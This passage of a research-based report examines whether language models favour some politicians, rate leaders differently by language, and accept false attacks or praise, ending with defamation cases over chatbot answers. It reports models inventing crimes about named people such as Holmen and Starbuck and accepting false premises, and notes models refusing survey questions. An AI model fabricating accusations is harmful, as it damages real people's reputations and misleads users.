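In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) directly asked eight models to rate the leaders of 197 countries. They used 39 questions adapted from opinion polls, such as whether a leader can get things done or evokes fear. They converted the models' answers from a four-point scale to a score from −1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable).

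| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Democratic leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta* | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
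| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

*These models often refused to answer, which makes their scores less reliable.

In English, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher, by 0.14 to 0.24, which is equivalent to moving eight to fourteen of the 39 answers by one step. In Mandarin, the gap shrank for six models and grew slightly for Gemini and Grok.

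The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the same models to name role models for 222 nationalities, more than a third of the political figures they named in English were authoritarian, including Bashar al-Assad of Syria. Perhaps the models took "role model" to mean someone historically important. Buyl and colleagues had avoided direct questions because, they argued, small changes in wording can change the answers and few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o is in the table, was one of several funders of the study.

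### Why the ratings differ

Part of Rozado's result may come from his grader, GPT-4o-mini. It was one of the seven models in the 2025 name-swap study, where it gave socially and economically progressive politicians better labels than conservative ones for identical sentences. If it did the same with Rozado's texts, it would have exaggerated the difference between left and right. Buyl and colleagues had each model grade its own writing, which Elbouanani and colleagues criticise because it may compound the model's biases. But a biased grader can't explain the name-swap results, because the researchers in that study already knew the right labels.

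Rozado also used a measure that needs no grader. He counted two-word phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use unusually often, and found that all the chat models' language was closer to the Democrats'. When the same method was applied to news outlets, its results had a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. But he points out that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English.

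Another possibility is that the people with low ratings deserve them. Few readers would want a neutral portrait of Hitler, and a leader who jails opponents should probably score worse than one who doesn't. Rozado grouped people by their politics without matching them for scandals or convictions, so an accurate account of someone's crimes would count as negative sentiment. Even in a name swap, the name may be relevant, for example because the person has a record of similar misconduct. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world.

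The leaders' conduct can't fully explain the ratings in the table, because the same leaders can be rated differently when the question is in another language. Ministral's average rating for authoritarian leaders rose from −0.21 in English to 0.28 in Mandarin. This could be due to differences in what people write in the two languages, translation, or post-training.

The influence of training text was already visible in 2020. After a phrase suggesting a CNN report, the largest GPT-2 model, trained on web pages, completed 62% of first names from the news with the famous person's surname, compared with 7% for a model trained on fiction. Hostile coverage could plausibly lower ratings in the same way, but none of the later studies measured how hostile each person's coverage was. Rozado suggests that Wikipedia, journalism and academic writing might pass on a left-wing slant, but he notes that they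 make up only a small part of the training text and leaves the cause open.

A model's rating of a person also reflects more than its estimate of their popularity. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) had models predict how favourably poll respondents would rate the candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. Their estimates for Trump were typically 5 to 8 points too low compared with two of the polls and too high compared with three others. For Kamala Harris, many models were off by more than 20 or 30 points. Models can evidently portray Trump badly without greatly underestimating how many Americans like him.

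Developers can change favourability after pretraining. Rozado included two experimental models that had extra training on left-wing and right-wing text, and each wrote about public figures with the matching slant. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary models, but with countries instead of people. They asked seven small models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a fictional dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from their maker's home country, though a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

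By contrast, the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues found slightly smaller differences between names in post-trained models than in base models. The effect was negligible by the researchers' own standard, and the two studies tested different kinds of judgement. Base models are also hard to test because they often ramble or ignore the question, so they may have a leaning that doesn't appear in their answers. Bladon and Bent concede that their test could have missed such a leaning.

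### Do the results still hold?

All the ratings of individual people above come from models that developers have since replaced. Rozado tested models from the GPT-4o period, as did Buyl and colleagues, and even the 2026 papers on politicians and leaders used models from 2025 or earlier. The exact scores, and especially any ranking of companies, are therefore out of date. The general pattern may have lasted longer. In the 2026 audit, differences between names were slightly larger for Alibaba's Qwen3 than for Qwen2.5 models of the same size, and they again grew with model size. But that audit left out GPT, Gemini and Claude because testing them on this scale would have cost too much.

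### A negative description can be true

None of these studies tested whether models are less careful with the facts when they portray someone badly. Rozado scored only the tone of his texts, so a real conviction and an invented one would probably both count as negative. Buyl and colleagues compared descriptions with Wikipedia summaries, but only to check that each description was of the right person and roughly correct about who they were.

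The name-swap studies give the model even less opportunity to fabricate, because the researchers supply the claim. In the misconduct task, the sentence states as fact that the politician hid business ties, and the model only rates how serious that is. Rating the same conduct as more serious for Grask than for Quillane would be unfair, but it wouldn't show that the model was more likely to accept a false report that Grask had hidden such ties.

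The accuracy results in that audit don't suggest that mistakes are confined to disliked politicians. Trump and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro were in the quarter of politicians for whom accuracy was lowest in more than 45% of the test combinations, but so were Ardern and Navalny. If factual caution worked the same way, models would also make more mistakes about Quillane, perhaps by accepting flattering stories about her too easily.

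## Do models believe false attacks more readily when they rate the target low?

The experiment closest to this question found that two models agreed more with false attacks on world leaders when a prompt told them to view those leaders unfavourably. The effect was weak in one model and absent for two leaders in the other. Agreement with false praise changed much more. In such experiments, "believing" a claim only means agreeing with it when asked, or answering as if it were true.

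### Six leaders and twelve false stories

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked versions of GPT-4o, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek available in March 2025 to rate six world leaders on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. All but DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping negatively.

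The second part used only GPT-4o and DeepSeek. In the prompt, the researchers told the model how favourably it viewed one of the leaders, on the same scale. The model then rated the leaders, which showed whether the instruction had worked, and stated how far it agreed with a list of claims from fact-checking websites. The list had one flattering and one damaging claim about each leader, all false or misleading. The prompt called them "statements" rather than "misinformation".

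| Leader | Flattering story | Damaging story |
|---|---|---|
| Macron | He offered refuge to American liberals upset that Trump had left the Paris climate agreement | His wife is transgender |
| Zelenskyy | He is the hero of our time and personally leads combat missions | He spends millions on luxury goods and villas |
| Putin | He is a strong leader and rides bears | He ordered the destruction of all COVID-19 vaccine stocks |
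| Trump | He didn't really lose the 2020 election | He faked having COVID-19 to win support before the election |
| Biden | He is the most competent president in international relations and got to know Xi as a professor | He committed voter fraud to steal the 2020 election |
| Xi | Putin knelt before him in Moscow | He was under house arrest during a military coup |

Chang and colleagues collected 500 answers at each of the five favourability settings and fitted a straight line:

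$$\text{agreement} = a + b\times\text{favourability}$$

The slope b measures how much agreement with a story changes as the assigned favourability rises. If models more readily accept attacks on people they rate low, b should be negative for the damaging stories. For example, on a five-point agreement scale, a slope of −0.5 would mean agreement was two points higher at the lowest favourability setting than at the highest.

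For flattering stories, both models had strongly positive slopes. For damaging stories, DeepSeek's slopes were strongly negative for most leaders but close to zero for Macron and Xi, because it disagreed about equally at every setting. GPT-4o's slopes for damaging stories were negative for all six leaders but much weaker than its slopes for flattering ones. So GPT-4o might accept the charity story only slightly more readily if told to dislike Senator Grask than if told to admire him. Whether it accepted a false story about Senator Quillane's heroism would depend much more on the opinion of her that the prompt assigned.

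Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to guardrails, the rules and training that developers use to restrict what a model writes. Guardrails against toxic content would block many attacks whatever the model's opinion of the target, but would let praise through. Some of DeepSeek's restrictions appear to be political. When the researchers asked it to rate Xi, its reasoning text regularly mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its answers left them out. The researchers suggest that recent favourable coverage of Macron or the story's reference to gender might explain his flat line.

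An example in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) fits the guardrail explanation. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to write a passage supporting the claim that leaked documents showed the Trump administration accusing the singer Billie Eilish of destroying the country. It readily wrote critical passages about controversial topics that it refused to support. Refusing to support a damaging claim can protect even a disliked figure, but it doesn't show that the model checked the claim. A model that refuses because a topic is sensitive would presumably refuse to support a true accusation too.

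### Was the model playing a part?

Assigning the opinion by prompt lets a study vary it while keeping the leader, his record and the story the same, so a history of similar misconduct can't explain the slope. This avoids much of the trouble that prior beliefs cause in studies of human motivated reasoning.

However, a model told that it views Putin very favourably may just be role-playing one of his admirers. The second part of the study didn't use the favourability ratings from the first. A model that rates Trump at 2 without being told to may therefore treat stories about him differently from a model instructed to rate him at 2. Users who ask about Grask normally don't tell the chatbot what to think of him, so the experiment may overstate the effect in ordinary use. It could also understate the effect if hostile training text influences answers in ways that a short instruction doesn't reproduce.

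The comparison between praise and attacks is not entirely fair, because the two kinds of statement differ in content. Three of the six flattering statements include an open compliment (Zelenskyy is a hero, Putin is strong, Biden is the most competent), while the damaging ones contain accusations or reports of events without a matching insult. Agreement with a compliment should rise with favourability, because a compliment is itself a favourable opinion. That may be why a favourable view of Putin made the models more likely to agree that he rides bears, even though it is no evidence that he does. Part of the difference between praise and attacks could therefore be a difference between opinions and factual claims.

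The stories also vary in plausibility. Suppose that disliking someone doubles the odds a model gives to any accusation against him. An accusation that started at 50% would rise to 67%, but one that started at 1% would rise only to about 2%. A far-fetched attack can therefore produce a nearly flat line even when dislike changes the odds by the same factor. The researchers didn't match the stories for plausibility, so the slopes for different leaders aren't really comparable.

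The two stories about the 2020 election are the closest to a matched pair. One flatters Trump by claiming that he didn't really lose, and the other damages Biden by claiming that he stole the election. The second claim implies the first, but GPT-4o's agreement depended strongly on its assigned opinion of Trump in the first story and only weakly on its assigned opinion of Biden in the second. This suggests that an explicit accusation makes GPT-4o more cautious. However, this is only one pair, and the Biden claim is also stronger because it accuses a specific person of a crime.

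Two of the damaging stories don't accuse the leader of wrongdoing. The one about Macron concerns his wife, and the one about Xi makes him a victim of his own army. The flattering story about Xi also humiliates Putin. These oddities matter a good deal because there is only one story of each kind per leader. Collecting 500 answers about a story makes its result more precise, but doesn't show how the model would treat another accusation against the same leader.

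The experiment also recorded only how strongly the models agreed with each claim. A model might give the vaccine story a low rating and still repeat it when a user asks for a list of Putin's misdeeds, or rate it a little higher but hedge whenever it comes up. It also isn't entirely clear which OpenAI model the researchers tested, because they mostly call it GPT-4o but once call it GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Either way, OpenAI and DeepSeek have since replaced the models used in the experiment.

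### False premises about German parties

A study of German politics seems to suggest the opposite. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, found that GPT-4o rejected false premises about the far-right party AfD much more often than those about other parties.

The researchers started from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website where voters compare their views with the parties' positions on 38 claims. They reversed the real positions of four parties and wrote questions that assumed the reversed positions were true. For example, the AfD supports permanent border controls between EU countries, so one question asked whether voters resented that it doesn't. The researchers asked three models 882 such questions in German, three times each. Seven annotators, including the researchers, read the answers and decided whether each one accepted the false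 premise, rejected it or left the matter unclear.

GPT-4o answered as follows:

| Party | Accepted | Unclear | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 40.9% | 19.2% | 39.9% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 51.1% | 23.0% | 26.0% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 50.9% | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| AfD (far right) | 22.5% | 17.0% | 60.5% |

The two smaller models showed no comparable difference. Llama 3 8B rejected 24% of the premises about the AfD and 29% of those about Die Linke, and Mistral 7B rejected between 9% and 13% for every party.

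To see whether GPT-4o knew more about the AfD, the researchers also asked it directly whether each party held each position. They asked about every position six times, three times in a form where the right answer was yes and three times where it was no. When GPT-4o got all six right, it rejected the false premise in all three attempts for 57% of the questions about the AfD and 46% to 52% of those about the other parties. The difference was larger when it got only two or three right, with the premise rejected every time for 25% of the AfD questions, 8% of the CDU/CSU questions and none of those about the SPD or Die Linke. The 25% appears to come from only about 24 questions, but it suggests that GPT-4o is more likely to reject claims about the AfD whether or not it knows the party's positions. Some of these rejections may reflect uncertainty, because the annotators counted "I don't know" as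 a rejection.

GPT-4o rejected falsehoods about the AfD more often, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it takes extra care with a disliked party. The falsehoods were about policy, not crimes or scandals, and they often made the AfD look more moderate by reversing its positions. For example, they claimed that the party opposed border controls and wanted the EU to keep investing in joint arms projects. Many of the party's critics would consider such claims closer to flattery than to an attack. GPT-4o may have rejected them for much the same reason that it disagreed with praise of a leader it had been told to dislike. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiment on world leaders, and it can't show how GPT-4o would respond to a false story about an AfD politician's tax fraud.

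Reversing a distinctive position may also produce a less believable claim. A companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), varied how probable the false scenario was. Both models it reports on, from the GPT and Llama families, rejected improbable scenarios more often. This could help explain why GPT-4o also rejected more premises about Die Linke, at the other end of the spectrum, than about the two centrist parties.

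Lachenmaier and colleagues are unsure whether to call the result political bias. The model may have copied people's habit of challenging claims about controversial subjects. They also point out that Die Linke is closer to the SPD than the AfD is to the CDU, so a fairer test might include a fringe far-left party.

The overall figures matter as much as the difference between parties. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected only 38% of the false premises. The researchers suspect that models copy the human habit of avoiding open disagreement, which would make them accept false premises they could have corrected. A model might therefore go along with a user who asks why Grask took the charity's money, and also with one who asks the same about Quillane. Reputation would then only change how often models accept the false premise.

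### The halo effect

People who dislike Grask because he is rude to waiters may find an accusation of charity fraud against him more believable. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which one impression of a person or thing affects judgements about its other qualities. The effect can help or hurt, depending on the first impression. If language models have a halo effect, that would be one way a low rating could make them less careful with the facts.

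Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found signs of one in all 20 models they tested. They wrote pairs of management questions that differed in one detail, which in the halo test gave a good or bad first impression of a business asset. In its most common form, their score for a pair is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)}$$

where a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the model's two answers and k is +1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. If one version gets a 6 and the other a 4, the score is 0.33. The average for the halo effect was 0.34, with GPT-4o at 0.33 and the other models between 0.14 and 0.53. A program that answered at random scored about zero. These are fairly large effects, but rating a business asset is a long way from deciding whether a senator committed fraud.

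In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, an invented discrimination case in which the employer was either ordinary or prestigious. The models made the prestigious company pay about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much for the same conduct. The ratio was 3 in the human study Liu used for comparison. In an invented embezzlement case, the defendant's job had a less consistent effect. DeepSeek gave a doctor about a year more in prison than a receptionist. The other models that answered gave sentences that differed by about three months or less, with some harsher on the doctor and others on the receptionist.

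Prestigious defendants faced higher damages when found liable here, so a good reputation doesn't always make a model more lenient. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because courts sometimes set damages high enough to hurt a rich defendant. The averages are also imprecise, because Liu used only ten answers per condition and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

Small changes in wording can also affect a model's judgements. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that rewording the prompt or switching models could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points when models labelled business texts. Liu's ratios might therefore be quite different with another version of the same case.

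Neither of these halo tests requires the model to judge whether something happened. Liu's prompts state the facts, and the business test involves no accusation. The tests make it more plausible that dislike of Grask could affect a model's view of the charity story, but they don't show that it does.

### Models with and without a political identity

Models might also judge evidence as partisans do. Much of the research on this asks the model to adopt a persona, such as a conservative voter, and the results depend heavily on whether the model is given one.

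*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on political motivated reasoning with ten models that were given no persona. Across the original studies, 8,558 people read about policies such as an energy law, fracking or tax cuts, with details designed to change their motives. In one study, some participants learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which pushed their opinions towards their party's position. The researchers gave the models the same texts and compared the average answers across conditions.

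They used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of conditions. If humans and models agree on which condition in a pair got more support, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree it is discordant. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model that ranked the conditions exactly as people did would score 1, and one whose ranking was unrelated to theirs would score about 0. No model had a strong positive correlation with the human results. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but it scored −0.26 on another study.

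The models may still have been biased, possibly in ways that human participants aren't. The experiments dealt with policies, so they didn't directly test how models judge accusations. Many models also declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku didn't give enough in any of them. The studies couldn't detect motivated reasoning when a model refused to give a rating, but that model might still show it in ordinary conversation.

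The models' opinions also matched their own judgements of the arguments less closely than people's did. In one study, the correlation between how much stronger people found the arguments for a policy and how much they supported it was 0.90, while the highest correlation for any model was 0.66. If a model's judgements are only loosely connected, its low rating of Grask would predict how it treats an accusation less well than a person's low rating would.

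Earlier researchers, including Saloni Dash and colleagues in 2025, had found human-like motivated reasoning in models with personas. Pate and colleagues tried demographic personas on one of the four studies but couldn't reproduce the human pattern. The results may differ because of the tasks, the models or the choice of personas, but Pate and colleagues didn't determine which.

Other work gives strong evidence that a persona can change how models respond to hostile messages. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six small open models rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half of the tweets used a propaganda technique (slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear). The models answered as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user.

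| Persona | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with these techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas rated ordinary tweets almost the same, but their ratings differed by a full point on tweets that used propaganda techniques such as name-calling. The gap was smaller for news articles, at about half a point for passages with these techniques and a quarter of a point for those without. Without a party label, the models gave the propaganda tweets low ratings, which is mildly reassuring. But endorsing a message differs from accepting a fact, because many slogans and insults make no checkable claim.

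A persona can also affect whether a model accepts plain errors. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up conversations in which models with personas received wrong answers from other models. The models accepted wrong answers much more often when they came from models with similar identities. This bias depends on who makes the claim, whereas the example of the two senators concerns whom the claim is about.

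These results make it more likely that Chang and colleagues measured something like a persona effect, since they also told the model what attitude to adopt. A chatbot could adopt an attitude in ordinary use if, for example, a user asked it to write as one of Grask's opponents. It is much less certain whether a chatbot has such an attitude without being told to adopt one.

### No direct test so far

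No one appears to have published an experiment that gives models equally plausible falsehoods, some damaging and some flattering, about real liked and disliked figures, and then checks the facts in their free-text answers. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), from Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, comes closest. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that were nearly identical except for the name of a politician or party, and asked models which was "more logically plausible". Some pairs described good conduct and others bad, up to serious crimes. The politicians included Biden, Obama and Kennedy on one side and Trump, Nixon and Bush on the other, along with leaders from India.

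The six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus, chose Democrats for good conduct 600 times and Republicans 48 times. For bad conduct, they chose Republicans 580 times and Democrats 43 times. They chose India's governing party, the BJP, more often than any other Indian party for both good and bad conduct, so they didn't treat every controversial party as simply bad.

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a ratio as large as 13 to 1. A model that considers an accusation of embezzlement 2.1% likely for one party and 2.0% likely for the other could pick the first party every time, but it might still refuse to state either accusation as fact. Some preferences could also reflect real events, since anyone who knows about Watergate would find certain kinds of misconduct more plausible for Nixon than for Obama. The test had no right answers, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't count mistakes.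 It does show that models readily link wrongdoing to one side when they have to choose, a leaning that could lead to a caution gap.

In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models write free-text answers to questions about 21,727 American news articles, using only the article itself. They then used a program to find sentences that the article didn't support. GPT-4o mini, the most accurate model, had about the same error rate for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources, at just under 8% of sentences. The other three made slightly more errors with left-leaning sources. But a second program classified 67.5% of all the unsupported sentences as left-leaning, and 63.2% of those in answers about right-leaning articles.

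A model can therefore make the same number of mistakes about two groups but make mistakes that favour one of them. A count of all errors would miss this if, for example, the false statements about Senator Quillane credited her with awards she never won and an equal number about Senator Grask accused him of fraud. The percentages are uncertain, because the second program had to label every sentence left or right, even one with no political content, and it made a fair number of mistakes in testing. Wang and colleagues also measured only political leaning, so a left-leaning sentence about healthcare counted as much as a false accusation against a Republican.

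*Apertus 1.5* (2026) tested whether Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, would accept a false accusation. The prompts assumed a nonexistent lawsuit involving a private person. The model almost always rejected the assumption, except in the one tested language with little training text. The other results varied considerably with the person's name, but the paper didn't compare liked and disliked people. Private people also rarely have thousands of hostile articles written about them, of the kind that might make a false lawsuit against Grask seem familiar.

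## What do the defamation cases show?

Several people have sued AI companies, or threatened to, because a model falsely accused them of crimes. The cases show that models sometimes fabricate very serious accusations against real people. They are much weaker evidence that models are less careful with the facts about disliked people, because none includes a proper comparison of a model's answers about liked and disliked people, and some of the worst accusations were against people who weren't disliked.

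| Person | Who they are | False claim | How far the case has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor who helped expose a bribery scandal | He went to prison for bribery (ChatGPT) | He threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but never did |
| Mark Walters | American gun-rights radio host | He embezzled money from a gun-rights group (ChatGPT) | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Private citizen in Norway | He murdered two of his sons (ChatGPT) | Complaint to Norway's data protection authority, March 2025 |
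| Robby Starbuck | American conservative activist | He took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol (Meta AI) | Settled, August 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck | The same | He committed sexual assault, a shooting and other crimes (Google's models) | Judge refused to dismiss the suit, July 2026 |
| Marsha Blackburn | Republican senator from Tennessee | She faced a rape accusation (Google's Gemma) | Letter to Google, October 2025, with no lawsuit |
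| James Keene | American author and former FBI informant | He is serving life for three murders (Google's AI Overviews) | Judge let most of the suit proceed, September 2026 |

### What the models wrote

In Walters's case, a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, which campaigns for gun rights. Riehl's question wasn't about Walters, but ChatGPT wrote that Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, according to the ABA Journal.

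Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer also correctly gave his home town and number of children, which made the rest look more believable. Hood was connected with the bribery scandal in ChatGPT's answer, but as the whistleblower. ChatGPT made up the crime in both cases, and neither man had a bad reputation that could explain it.

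Keene's reputation is more mixed. He pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and was sentenced to ten years in prison, then earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes four statements that Keene says appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Three allegedly came up in searches for his net worth, including one that he was serving life for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements. A life sentence would fit Hall better, so the model may have confused the two men.

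Starbuck has the longest list of accusations. He is known for social media campaigns against diversity programmes at companies such as Walmart and Harley-Davidson (Claims Journal, 2026). In his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he alleges that in 2023 Google's Bard chatbot called him an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles, videos and books that don't exist. But he is suing over later statements. In the ruling of the same name, Judge Adams (2026) lists 22 of them, dated August 14 to October 17, 2025. They include accusations of child rape, a conviction for assault and a guilty plea after a shooting. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true.

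Many of the examples in the complaint came from Gemma, a family of relatively small models that Google publishes for developers. Its answers credited the story of sexual misconduct to different outlets and gave Starbuck two different ex-wives, although he is still married to his first wife. In one answer the accusations had led to no legal cases, while in another he had sued his accusers. These details look newly invented each time, much like the three wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from one model. The theme of sexual misconduct did recur, which might reflect a leaning in the model, or users might just have kept asking about it.

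The wording of each question helps show how the model's caution failed. The searches for Keene's net worth didn't mention crime, so the model introduced any crime in the answers itself. When someone asked Gemma how many victims Starbuck had, it accepted the false premise and made up a number, at least eight women. The question about Blackburn mentioned a crime without assuming it had happened. Asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma invented a story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign. No such accusation exists, and she didn't run for the state senate until 1998. A careful model could have replied that it knew of no such accusation.

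### Google's reply

Google first responded publicly to Starbuck by saying that his claims mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That explanation could cover the false link to Spencer, but not the 22 statements in the lawsuit, which came almost two years later.

In court, Google argued that Starbuck had misused developer tools to induce hallucinations. Particle.news' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs* adds that Google criticised him for not disclosing his prompts or identifying anyone who believed the answers. Another Particle.news report, *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*, says the company had already said it couldn't reproduce many of the results in its consumer products.

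The missing prompts leave a gap in the evidence. If a model invents a crime in 2% of its answers, no matter whom they are about, a person who asks 500 questions should expect about ten invented crimes. Twenty-two false statements therefore mean little without the number of questions asked. Leading questions could also raise the rate, although a careful model should resist them.

Starbuck also alleges that other people received false answers without his involvement. He says a woman asked him whether "all those women" had accused him, because a member of her mothers' group had pulled up a Google AI biography of him, and that a stranger believed he had joined the Capitol riot. Nobody has tested these accounts in court, and Starbuck hasn't named either person.

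Google responded to Blackburn by removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions, and kept the model available to developers. The distinction between products is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Gemma answered as it did. A developer could also build Gemma into a chatbot whose users don't know which model they are talking to.

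### Actual malice is not hostility

Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision, public officials in the United States have had to prove "actual malice" to win damages for defamation, and the Court later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They must prove this with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than showing that something is more likely than not.

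Despite its name, actual malice depends on whether a publisher knew its story was false or had serious doubts about it, not on whether it disliked the subject. A newspaper that admires Senator Quillane still acts with actual malice if it prints a damaging story about her that it knows is false. If the same newspaper loathes Senator Grask, it can print a story about him without actual malice as long as it believes the story and has no serious doubts.

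When a model writes the statement, the legal question is what people in the company knew. Adams explains that a plaintiff must eventually connect that knowledge to whoever was responsible for publishing the statement. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, likewise writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) that the relevant state of mind must be on the part of the company, "not on the part of the AI".

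A maker's legal liability therefore doesn't reliably show whether its model has a caution gap. A model might falsely accuse disliked figures ten times as often as liked ones, and its maker could still win every case if nobody there knew of or suspected the false statements. The maker could also lose a case over a model with no caution gap if staff learned of a false accusation and did nothing about it.

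Walters lost partly because of this rule. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes three grounds for the judgment. First, no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone acted with actual malice. An expert testified that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters offered no evidence against this. Third, Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages.

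Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would make errors. The judge answered that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company had been. The court did not need to consider whether ChatGPT was harder on gun-rights advocates than on other people, and Walters's case would have been almost as weak if he had been widely liked.

The Starbuck and Keene rulings came at a much earlier stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. In Delaware, a claim can go forward if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Adams wrote that her ruling did not express agreement with Starbuck's allegations. Her refusal to dismiss his suit is therefore not a finding that Google's models are biased or that anyone at Google acted with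 malice.

Judge Thomas Durkin, who is hearing Keene's case, also distinguished it from Walters's. In his view, a journalist who asks a chatbot for a summary after many warnings is in a different position from someone who types a name into Google to learn a fact. Google replied that AI Overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyer reported test searches that showed no such notice, so the judge left the question open.

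A general notice is a poor substitute for a hedge, whatever its legal effect, because it accompanies true and false statements alike. It gives a reader no more reason to doubt the murders than the date of birth. If a model states a rumour as fact about Grask but hedges it for Quillane, putting the same notice under both answers does not reduce the difference.

The company's state of mind can matter less outside American defamation law. Australian law doesn't require public figures to prove actual malice. The privacy group noyb's complaint for Holmen relies on the European rule that personal data must be accurate.

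### What changes when the company knows

A warning can make actual malice easier to prove, because the company can no longer say it was unaware of the problem. Starbuck says he tagged Google and several of its managers on X in December 2023 and again in February 2024, and exchanged emails with an employee. He then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after the second letter.

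But a warning about one false statement doesn't give a company knowledge of later ones. When Google was warned in 2023 that Bard had linked Starbuck to Spencer, it couldn't have known that another model would invent a shooting two years later. At most, the warning put Google on notice that its products made things up about him. The court also doesn't know what the 2025 letters contained. Adams allowed the warnings to count for now because they might have described the same accusations and reached the people responsible.

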